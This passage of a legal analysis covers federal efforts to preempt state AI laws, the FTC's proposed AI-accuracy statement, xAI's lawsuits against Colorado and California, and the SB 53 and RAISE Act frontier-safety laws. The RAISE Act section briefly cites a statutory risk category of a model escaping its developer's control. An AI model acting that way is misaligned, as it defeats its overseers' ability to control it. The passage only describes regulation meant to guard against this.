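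Courts have already ruled on grant conditions that agencies added on a president's instructions. After Trump ordered agencies to keep federal money from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their help with immigration enforcement, the Department of Transportation required its grant recipients to agree to cooperate. In November 2025, Bullock reports, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions. That ruling could change on appeal, and appeals courts disagreed about similar conditions in Trump's first term. Several found that Congress had not authorized the immigration conditions that the Justice Department put on police grants, but the Second Circuit, in New York, found in 2020 that it had.

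These precedents may matter more for the other grants that Trump told agencies to review. Federal agencies give state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and Bullock estimates that more than a quarter of it is discretionary. Under the order, an agency that finds it has the power may require a state not to pass a conflicting AI law, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the money. Some grant statutes give the agency almost complete discretion, and the administration's case would be much stronger for those grants than for BEAD.

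### Getting the BEAD question into court

The administration's strongest defense of the BEAD condition is procedural. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions in the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states probably could not argue, as they did in Rhode Island, that the agency acted arbitrarily. Congress also limited challenges to a single federal court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold NTIA's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

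The states could reply that the limit on review covers only decisions made "under this section", which would exclude a decision beyond NTIA's authority, and that courts are reluctant to read such limits as barring constitutional claims. McGrail concedes that in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court described the exception for decisions beyond an agency's authority as narrow. The constitutional claim may therefore be safer. It would still depend on the same statute, because under *Pennhurst* the question would be whether Congress had given the states clear notice that their AI laws could cost them broadband money.

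NTIA has not issued the grant condition, so states have little to challenge for now. Legislators in states such as Louisiana and Missouri have to guess which AI bills the Commerce Department would call onerous. Meanwhile, the federal government has not released the money, and no one has asked a court whether the threat is lawful.

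## The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy

Trump's order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, the agency voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement under which companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's AI Act "appears to coerce" companies into altering outputs, and that federal law implicitly preempts such an act wherever the two conflict.

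Congress has not given the FTC a statute on AI. The agency relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) it concedes that the Act does not expressly preempt state law. It therefore has to show a conflict, and it does so in four steps:

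1. AI companies tell consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output they can, and consumers reasonably believe it.
2. A company that steers its system toward some other goal without saying so deceives those consumers, whatever its motive.
3. Some state laws, Colorado's above all, push companies to steer their systems that way.
4. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts it.

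Suppose a landlord uses an AI tool to rank applicants by how likely they are to pay the rent. The developer fears a discrimination suit under state law, so it removes a piece of credit history that predicts payment well but lowers the scores of one racial group, and it doesn't tell the landlord. Under the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived the landlord, and trying to comply with state law is no defense.

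### Whether undisclosed steering is deception

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC finds the representation in marketing such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, objects in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that advertising law treats such slogans as puffery, meaning boasts that nobody takes literally. He notes that when an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence of what consumers understood, and that it has offered none here.

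The FTC's main evidence about consumers is that over 90% of the time they accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they think developers trained the chatbots to do. The FTC also concedes that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. It therefore needs a way to tell an expected objective from a deceptive one, and it admits that the exact line "may be difficult to draw".

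The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favors national AI rules, adds that AI companies warn users about mistakes. OpenAI says that "accuracy will never reach 100%." This objection is weaker than it looks, because the FTC's complaint is about what the system aims at. A warning about occasional mistakes would not disclose that a company had deliberately skewed its system's answers.

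The FTC also objects to some hidden aims but not others. Its examples of deceptive steering include "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices". But Spencer Fane (2026), a law firm, reports that the agency does not object to blocking illegal content, preventing cyberattacks, or false answers that result from real technical limits. Sayyed thinks these exceptions may be sensible policy but do not follow from the law of deception, since a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what she asked for. The FTC could answer that people expect safety limits but not ideological ones. That may well be true, but the agency would have to produce evidence for it.

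The theory would work best against a company that made a specific promise. If a developer advertised a politically neutral chatbot and secretly trained it to favor one party, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. The agency has much less support for presuming that the whole industry made the same implied promise.

### Whether any state law requires false output

The FTC does not identify a state law that orders companies to produce false answers. It predicts that a developer might "suppress accuracy" to avoid liability and then hide the fact. Colorado had already replaced its 2024 law by the time the FTC published its proposal, but the agency objects that under the new version a developer could still be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) interprets the concern as one about incentives,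 since a developer facing that liability may constrain its model's outputs. Such an incentive is not a legal requirement, and ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both the state and Section 5.

The FTC also assumes that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), in a comment that 20 other attorneys general signed, gives counterexamples. A genetics tool trained mostly on people of one race gave less accurate results for patients of other races, so correcting the imbalance would make it more accurate. A tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle federal claims that its hiring software automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. Removing that rule would not have made the software worse at finding good tutors.

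But the attorneys general go too far when they write that no change made to comply with the law reduces accuracy. The landlord's tool became slightly worse at predicting who will pay the rent when the developer dropped credit history. States that judge a tool by its unequal results will sometimes cause such a trade-off, and the FTC is right that a customer might want to know about it.

But the FTC's reasoning would also apply to compliance with federal law. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read the federal ban on job discrimination to cover some practices that exclude one group more than others without good reason, even if the employer meant no harm. A company that adjusted its hiring software to comply would be doing what the FTC calls deceptive when a state requires it. The FTC has also used Section 5 against biased systems. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the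 Federal Trade Commission* (2026), filed by the privacy research group EPIC, cites the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system caused "substantial injury", especially to Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. EPIC concludes that a company that ignored state laws on biased AI would be more likely to violate Section 5 than one that obeyed them, and also argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law.

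### Whether disclosure removes the conflict

The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by telling the truth about its model's aims. The developer in the rental example could write next to each score, "We left out some credit history to comply with state discrimination law." The landlord would then know what the score measures. Sayyed points out that Section 5 liability comes from a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, not from the design choice itself. The FTC's concession therefore defeats its claim that a state ban on discrimination conflicts with Section 5, since a developer can comply with both.

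The FTC requires these disclosures to be about as prominent and persistent as the impression they correct, so a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that it is unclear whether a platform could meet this standard by simply stating that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law. If the FTC rejected every practical disclosure, it could try to use its enforcement policy to make it impossible to comply with both state law and Section 5, but a court would still decide what Section 5 requires.

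Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could instead argue obstacle preemption, on the theory that state laws make hidden distortion more likely by pressing developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. Sayyed answers that a burdensome disclosure does not by itself make the state law an obstacle. ICLE adds that Section 5 is very broad and has long coexisted with state consumer protection laws, many of them modeled on it, so it is hard to claim that Congress wanted to displace them. Justice Gorsuch, who doubts obstacle preemption, wrote in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) that courts must look for preemptive purpose in a statute's "text and structure", and the FTC points to nothing in either.

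A real conflict would arise if a state ordered rental-scoring companies to change their results and also forbade them to tell landlords, because a company could not obey without misleading its customers. The state would probably lose under *PLIVA*, the generic-drug case, at least on the ban on telling landlords. Nobody in the debate has named a state AI law that does this.

### The power an agency needs to preempt

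Even if the argument about conflict is sound, the FTC can displace state law only with power that Congress has delegated to it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC had tried to make states use its method of depreciating telephone equipment when they set local rates, arguing that the states' methods would frustrate federal policy. The Supreme Court ruled for the states because Congress had reserved regulation of local service to them. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" a valid state law until Congress confers that power.

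In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's ban on cities imposing stricter technical standards for cable television signal quality than its own. The Court did so because Congress had given the FCC authority over those standards and had shown no objection to its earlier practice of preempting local ones. An agency that makes a binding rule within its authority can displace state law even if the statute does not mention preemption.

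Congress has let the FTC write binding rules that define particular deceptive practices, which helps the agency more than its critics usually admit. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC rule that banned certain consumer debt collection methods, although some states allowed them. Sayyed says the FTC would have to use the same procedure here, which Congress deliberately made slow, with advance notice, informal hearings and court review. The FTC would also need evidence that the steering it describes happens. Sayyed found that the agency's main factual support was one news story about remarks by an Anthropic employee.

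The FTC chose a policy statement instead, which the law firm BCLP (2026) says is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The statement would indicate which companies the FTC might sue, but it would not bind judges or create a duty that a state law could conflict with. After *Wyeth*, courts give an agency's opinion on preemption only as much weight as its reasoning justifies. The CFTC, by contrast, issued binding rules under a statute that let it define swaps.

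The narrower claim that obeying state law does not excuse a company from Section 5 would survive these objections. A federal appeals court held as much in *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), where the FTC acted against a retailer whose conduct the court assumed was legal in Illinois. ICLE suspects that the agency may mean only this, and Sayyed recommends that it say only this. The state law would then remain in force, and a company that followed it would have to be honest about doing so.

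### The comments and the FTC's next step

ICLE and Sayyed both accept that Section 5 covers AI companies, and ICLE also agrees with the FTC that uniform federal rules may serve consumers better than a patchwork. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, supports the agency's wider premise in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), which calls the integrity of AI systems a consumer protection issue. Arnold & Porter expects some companies to welcome an argument that they could use against state rules. But both supporters and opponents of state regulation objected to the preemption claim, which is a bad sign for its chances in court, whatever the judge's view of state regulation.

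Civil rights and consumer groups, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations, have asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the claim that removing bias deceives consumers. EPIC's larger complaint is that the administration is trying to get from an agency what Congress refused to pass in 2025.

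The First Amendment objections may outlast the preemption objections, because they would apply even if the FTC deleted everything it wrote about state law. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, joined Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future in arguing that the FTC would become an "arbiter" of which AI outputs are accurate enough. They also warn of jawboning, in which officials use vague threats to get companies to change what they publish. Sayyed and ICLE raise similar concerns about government control of the viewpoint of a model's answers. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is sound for advertising but weaker for the answers a company's chatbot gives.

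The FTC has apparently not adopted a final statement. The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and there has been no sign of a final version since. The draft can still influence companies. EPIC says it discourages them from following state laws by threatening federal enforcement. A company that ignored its state's law because of the draft would be taking a large risk, since the state could penalize it at once and no court has accepted the FTC's theory. Disclosing the adjustment would cost less and satisfy both the state and the FTC.

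### The FCC

The FCC's proceeding on a disclosure standard for AI models is still waiting for Commerce's list. But the FCC had already taken up state AI laws in a docket on barriers to building wired networks, where EPIC and a group of state attorneys general had filed objections by mid-December 2025. The FCC does not appear to have preempted any state AI law.

The FCC has a delegated power in network construction proceedings that the FTC lacks. Section 253 of the Communications Act directs the FCC to preempt state and local requirements that prohibit telecommunications service or have that effect. The FCC could use this power against a city that refused to let a company lay cable, and conceivably against a state AI rule that stopped a phone company from running its network. But a law requiring a chatbot company to publish a safety plan doesn't stop anyone from offering phone service, so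 an FCC order preempting it would conflict with *Louisiana*.

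## Lawsuits against Colorado's AI Act and California's training-data law

No judge has considered the FTC's argument that federal law preempts Colorado's AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act in April 2026 on other grounds, arguing that Colorado had violated the Constitution. It had made a constitutional challenge to a California law on training data a few months earlier. The two suits show how a developer can challenge a state AI law when Congress has passed no AI statute to override it.

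### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, such as one about a job, loan, apartment, school place or medical care. The act was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on race, sex, age, disability and similar traits. Because the definition included impact, a hiring tool could discriminate under the act even if nobody intended it to.

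Developers had to use reasonable care to protect residents from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. They had to tell their business customers what kinds of data they had used and how they had tested for bias. They also had to publish a summary of how they managed the risk. If a developer learned that its system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general. Deployers had a similar duty of care and had to adopt a risk-management policy, carry out impact assessments and notify the people affected. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

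The act never took effect. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, he published his reservations, including that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. In 2025 Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats, including U.S. Senator Michael Bennet, pressed the legislature for a delay (KUNC, 2026). A special session that August moved the effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (Baker Botts, 2026). Legislators could agree only on the later date, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

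### Six claims, none of them preemption

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, contains six claims against Weiser. Two rest on the First Amendment, two on interstate commerce, one on vagueness and one on equal protection. None is a preemption claim.

The federal statute that came closest to preempting Colorado's law was Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination and displaces state laws that require or permit what it forbids. Colorado exempted AI used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI could have argued that this permitted illegal preferences. But exempting a practice from one state statute does not make it legal under other laws, and Colorado's act expressly let companies comply with federal law.

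xAI's main First Amendment claim was that the duty of care would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, produces. The company argues that training a model is an editorial process, since developers choose the data and decide which answers to reward. In its example, a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could tune a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best basketball player instead of Nikola Jokić. xAI relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to display as expression.

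xAI's free-speech argument is stronger for a chatbot's opinions than for its work on a mortgage application. Colorado's duty concerned decisions about people's jobs, loans and homes, which states have long regulated even when making them involves speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. xAI had a better argument that the act was too broad, because it covered "any content" that a deployer used as a basis for a decision, which could include interview questions that Grok drafted.

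xAI's other First Amendment claim challenged the disclosures about bias. The company argued that describing its work on "algorithmic discrimination" would make it adopt Colorado's contested definition of the term. xAI raised a related objection in California, and a judge there has ruled on it.

xAI argued that the act's diversity exemption violated equal protection because Colorado would punish unequal results in general but spare those it approved of, including results based on race. The exemption was the most vulnerable part of the act, although the state could have answered that it didn't require anyone to prefer one race over another. A court could also have struck down the exemption and left the rest of the act in place.

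In its commerce claims, xAI objected that the act followed Colorado residents into other states. If a Coloradan visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used Grok to make a medical decision, xAI could be liable in Colorado, although it built Grok in California. A judge could have avoided that problem by reading the act to cover only decisions made in Colorado. xAI also asked the court to weigh the act's burden on commerce against its local benefits, under the dormant Commerce Clause. To show that the benefits were small, it argued that existing laws already prohibit discriminatory outcomes in the same areas. This contradicted its First Amendment claim, in which it had described those laws as targeting intentional discrimination and Colorado's as reaching far beyond them.

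In its vagueness challenge, xAI asked whether "historical discrimination" included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also objected to "reasonable care", a weak example because juries routinely apply that standard in negligence cases. The definition of "substantial factor" was a stronger example because it might have covered a judge who used AI to put clerkship applicants' names and grades into a spreadsheet.

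### The Justice Department's claim

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. This was its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department could intervene without arguing preemption because the Civil Rights Act gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. Colorado did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day.

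The Justice Department (2026) made only an equal protection argument, but it objected both to the exemption and to Colorado's requirement that companies prevent unintentional unequal effects. It reasoned that a deployer afraid of liability for a gap between racial groups will adjust its system with race in mind until the gap closes, so the state is in effect coercing racial balancing.

That argument would also threaten Title VII's rule against some unintentional discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about firefighters' promotions, that the Court would one day have to reconcile such rules with equal protection. Colorado's defenders could point to the word "unlawful" in the act's definition. If that word limited the act to disparities that other laws already prohibited, a statistical gap alone would not violate it.

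### The replacement of May 2026

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It removes companies' affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and leaves mostly disclosure requirements.

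| Subject | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 replacement (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" such a decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination laws apply |
| What developers tell deployers | Training data, tests for bias and steps taken against it | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limits, instructions for human review |
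| What developers tell the public and the state | A published summary of risk management; reports of discrimination within 90 days | Nothing comparable |
| Deployers' internal work | Risk-management policy and impact assessments | Records kept for three years |
| What the affected person gets | Notice, reasons for a refusal, correction of data, an appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
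| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, often after a 60-day chance to fix the violation (until 2030) |

If a bank used a scoring tool to reject a loan application, the 2024 act would have required both the bank and the tool's developer to take care beforehand that the tool did not disadvantage a racial group. The replacement requires the bank to tell the applicant that it uses such a tool and, after the rejection, to explain the tool's role. An applicant who suspects discrimination can sue under older laws. The court would then divide liability between the bank and the developer according to fault, and the developer would be liable only if the bank had used the tool as the developer intended. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the replacement also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other party.

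The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also removed much of what xAI had attacked, including the term "algorithmic discrimination," the diversity exemption, and the "substantial factor" test. The new law does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid them. This exclusion may not fully protect xAI, which told the court that business customers already use Grok for such decisions. The objection about state borders also survives in part, because the new law still covers job applicants who live in Colorado and does not say where the job must be.

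Colorado's drafters accounted for federal statutes that do preempt state law. A lender that sends the notice required by federal credit law need not send a second one if the first also covers what Colorado requires. Medical devices that the FDA oversees are exempt, and nobody has to make a disclosure that federal law prohibits. These provisions avoid most of the conflicts that the credit-reporting and medical-device statutes could otherwise have created, and the state gave up little by including them, since the federal rules would have prevailed anyway.

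### A stay instead of a ruling

xAI's suit is still pending. On April 27, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge put it on hold and barred Weiser from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement passed in that session. The order is in the docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Weiser finishes the rules that implement the law, and can amend its complaint. He can then punish only violations that occur more than 14 days after the court rules on that request. By mid-November the docket showed no such request.

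The replacement requires Weiser to adopt the main rules by January 1, 2027. If he adopts them around then, xAI's deadline would fall around the end of January, and a ruling would come later. So although companies must comply from January 1, the attorney general cannot penalize them for lapses in the first weeks, and possibly months. The order protects every company the law covers, not only xAI. It does not stop individuals from suing under older discrimination laws.

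No judge has assessed the constitutional claims, and the case was a poor test of them because Weiser had little reason to spend money defending a law he wanted the legislature to change. He had called the 2024 act "really problematic" eight months before xAI sued, and the complaint quotes him.

### Why Colorado rewrote the act

The order of events suggests that pressure inside Colorado was the main cause. By June 2024, before Trump's second term began, the governor, the attorney general and the sponsor had agreed to revise the act. Legislators then tried to do so over two years and three sessions, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). In *Colorado Act Legislation*, the law firm Taft describes long negotiations between consumer advocates and companies, many of which feared that the 2024 act would drive technology firms out of the state.

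Polis's working group published its draft on March 17, 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued. Rodriguez spoke favorably of it that month, saying the group had "kept the framework", according to the Rocky Mountain Voice, a regional outlet. The replacement's basic design therefore cannot have been a response to the lawsuit.

The lawsuits may explain why Colorado's legislature succeeded in 2026 after failing in earlier sessions. On April 9 nobody had introduced a bill, and the session was due to end in mid-May. Three weeks later legislators had a bill, which they passed almost unanimously. But they also faced a June 30 deadline, when the 2024 act would have taken effect. They passed the bill even though the April 27 order had eased that deadline by suspending enforcement, which suggests that most of them supported it on its merits.

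Executive Order 14365 is the hardest influence to measure. Trump singled out Colorado's act in December 2025, so the state was under federal threat when Polis's group published its draft. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to wider concern about overregulation, and cites the administration's campaign and the European Union's decision to delay its own AI Act as signs of that concern. The European agreement dates from May 2026, too late to have prompted a draft written in March. The order could have helped those who wanted a narrower law, but it did not create their case, because legislators had postponed the act four months before Trump signed the order.

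### California's law on training data

xAI's other suit concerns California's AB 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI that Californians can use have had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it. The law lists twelve kinds of information, as Goodwin (2026) explains. They include where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether the developer trained on synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

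PPC Land reports that the duty covers systems released since January 2022, including some no longer in regular use. Systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are those built for national defense and offered only to federal agencies.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, so xAI again relied on constitutional rights and not on preemption. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", PPC Land reports, and argued that the state was compelling it to speak.

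The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a trade secret can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal officials could owe a pesticide company compensation for disclosing its data if they had promised secrecy when the company submitted it. The company had no claim for data it submitted knowing that disclosure was possible. xAI's best argument is therefore that AB 2013 applies to models released as far back as 2022. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before Newsom signed the bill, so it could not have known when it trained them that California would require a description of the data. The argument is weaker for later models, which xAI chose to train and sell after the law was enacted.

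### When a state may compel a disclosure

A law that dictates the content of speech must ordinarily pass strict scrutiny, a demanding test that California's AB 2839 on election deepfakes failed. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) created an exception. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. It reasoned that a business has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services. A state can therefore require such disclosures if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

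*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the exception. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled for the clinics because the notice described someone else's services and abortion is a controversial subject. But the majority said it was not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products."

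In its Colorado complaint, xAI read *Zauderer* as covering only misleading advertisements. Appeals courts have applied it more broadly, upholding country-of-origin labels on meat and calorie counts on menus, both of which xAI cites as examples of purely factual disclosures. But xAI can cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit sided with Musk's social network against a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The law would have required the company to describe its policies on a divisive subject in the state's terms.

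AB 2013 looks more like the meat label because it requires facts about a company's own product, such as whether the company licensed a dataset and when it collected the data. An admission that a developer trained on copyrighted books is factual, even if a developer facing a copyright suit may dislike making it. Colorado's 2024 disclosures were closer to *X Corp.*, because a developer would have had to assess its own model using the state's definition of discrimination. xAI went too far, though, when it argued that disclosures are controversial because scholars disagree about how to measure bias. A company can report which test it ran without taking a side on which test is best.

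### The ruling and the appeal

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and criticized its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company that claims a trade secret has to identify the secret and show how the required summary would reveal it. This means giving the court information the company wants to keep private, but courts routinely accept such evidence under seal.

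The ruling leaves open whether AB 2013 is constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as saying xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning, but in the Ninth Circuit a possibility is not enough for a preliminary injunction. xAI could still win with better evidence, most plausibly on its older models. California's Justice Department welcomed the ruling as a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

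xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the judges will have to decide how far *X Corp.* extends. If they limit it to contested topics such as hate speech, states can probably require factual statements about how a developer builds a model. If they apply it to any report that a company would not otherwise publish, many transparency laws would face strict scrutiny.

### What a constitutional claim can win

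A developer that relies on the Constitution gets a narrower remedy than one that relies on preemption. A federal statute can displace a whole category of state laws, including future ones. A constitutional ruling removes particular provisions, which the state can then rewrite. Colorado made most of xAI's claims obsolete by deleting a definition and an exemption, and it still regulates automated decisions.

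The constitutional claims against these state laws could also limit Congress. If the First Amendment bars California from making xAI describe its training data, a federal law with the same requirement would be just as vulnerable. The Justice Department's equal protection theory would apply to federal agencies too, because the Fifth Amendment holds the federal government to the same standard. A company that wants to replace state rules with a single federal disclosure law therefore has reason to be wary of a broad constitutional ruling against the states.

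## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

xAI challenged two state laws, but apparently nobody has sued over the ones that deal most directly with the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that copied much of California's text. Both make frontier developers explain how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and report certain incidents to the state. Neither lets an official decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

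SB 53 is a compromise. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wiener left both requirements out of SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

### Who must do what

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It counts as a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

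Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses, and must report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what they do in that case, how they use outside evaluators, and how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally.

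The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

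| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower terms | Yes, for some employees | None |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
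| Registration with the state | No | Yes, for large developers |

The laws set no minimum level of safety and let each developer choose what its framework promises, but a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. This makes previously voluntary promises enforceable and also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

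SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger, according to CalMatters (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed this group. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the changes removed contractors and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Another change means that companies' assessments of internal-use risks are no longer public, and only the state receives summaries of them. A contract engineer who noticed a problem in one of those internal systems would have neither SB 53's protection nor a public document to compare it with.

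### How New York's law came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

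The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that fewer companies now count as large developers. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells little would escape the extra duties in both states, however capable its models are. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act does not require outside audits, has no whistleblower terms, and sets lower fines.

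New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and added a registration requirement. From January 1, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement identifying its owners and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The office has opened registration, and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

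MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in two large states could better withstand federal preemption. This is true politically, because matching rules make it harder to complain of a patchwork, but it makes no difference to the legal tests, which compare a state law with federal law rather than with other states' laws.

### Federal equivalents and city ordinances

SB 53 provides for eventual action by Congress or a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard satisfies California's reporting duty for as long as it meets that standard, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't. California could therefore enforce designated federal guidance against any company that chose to follow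 it, even if no federal agency could.

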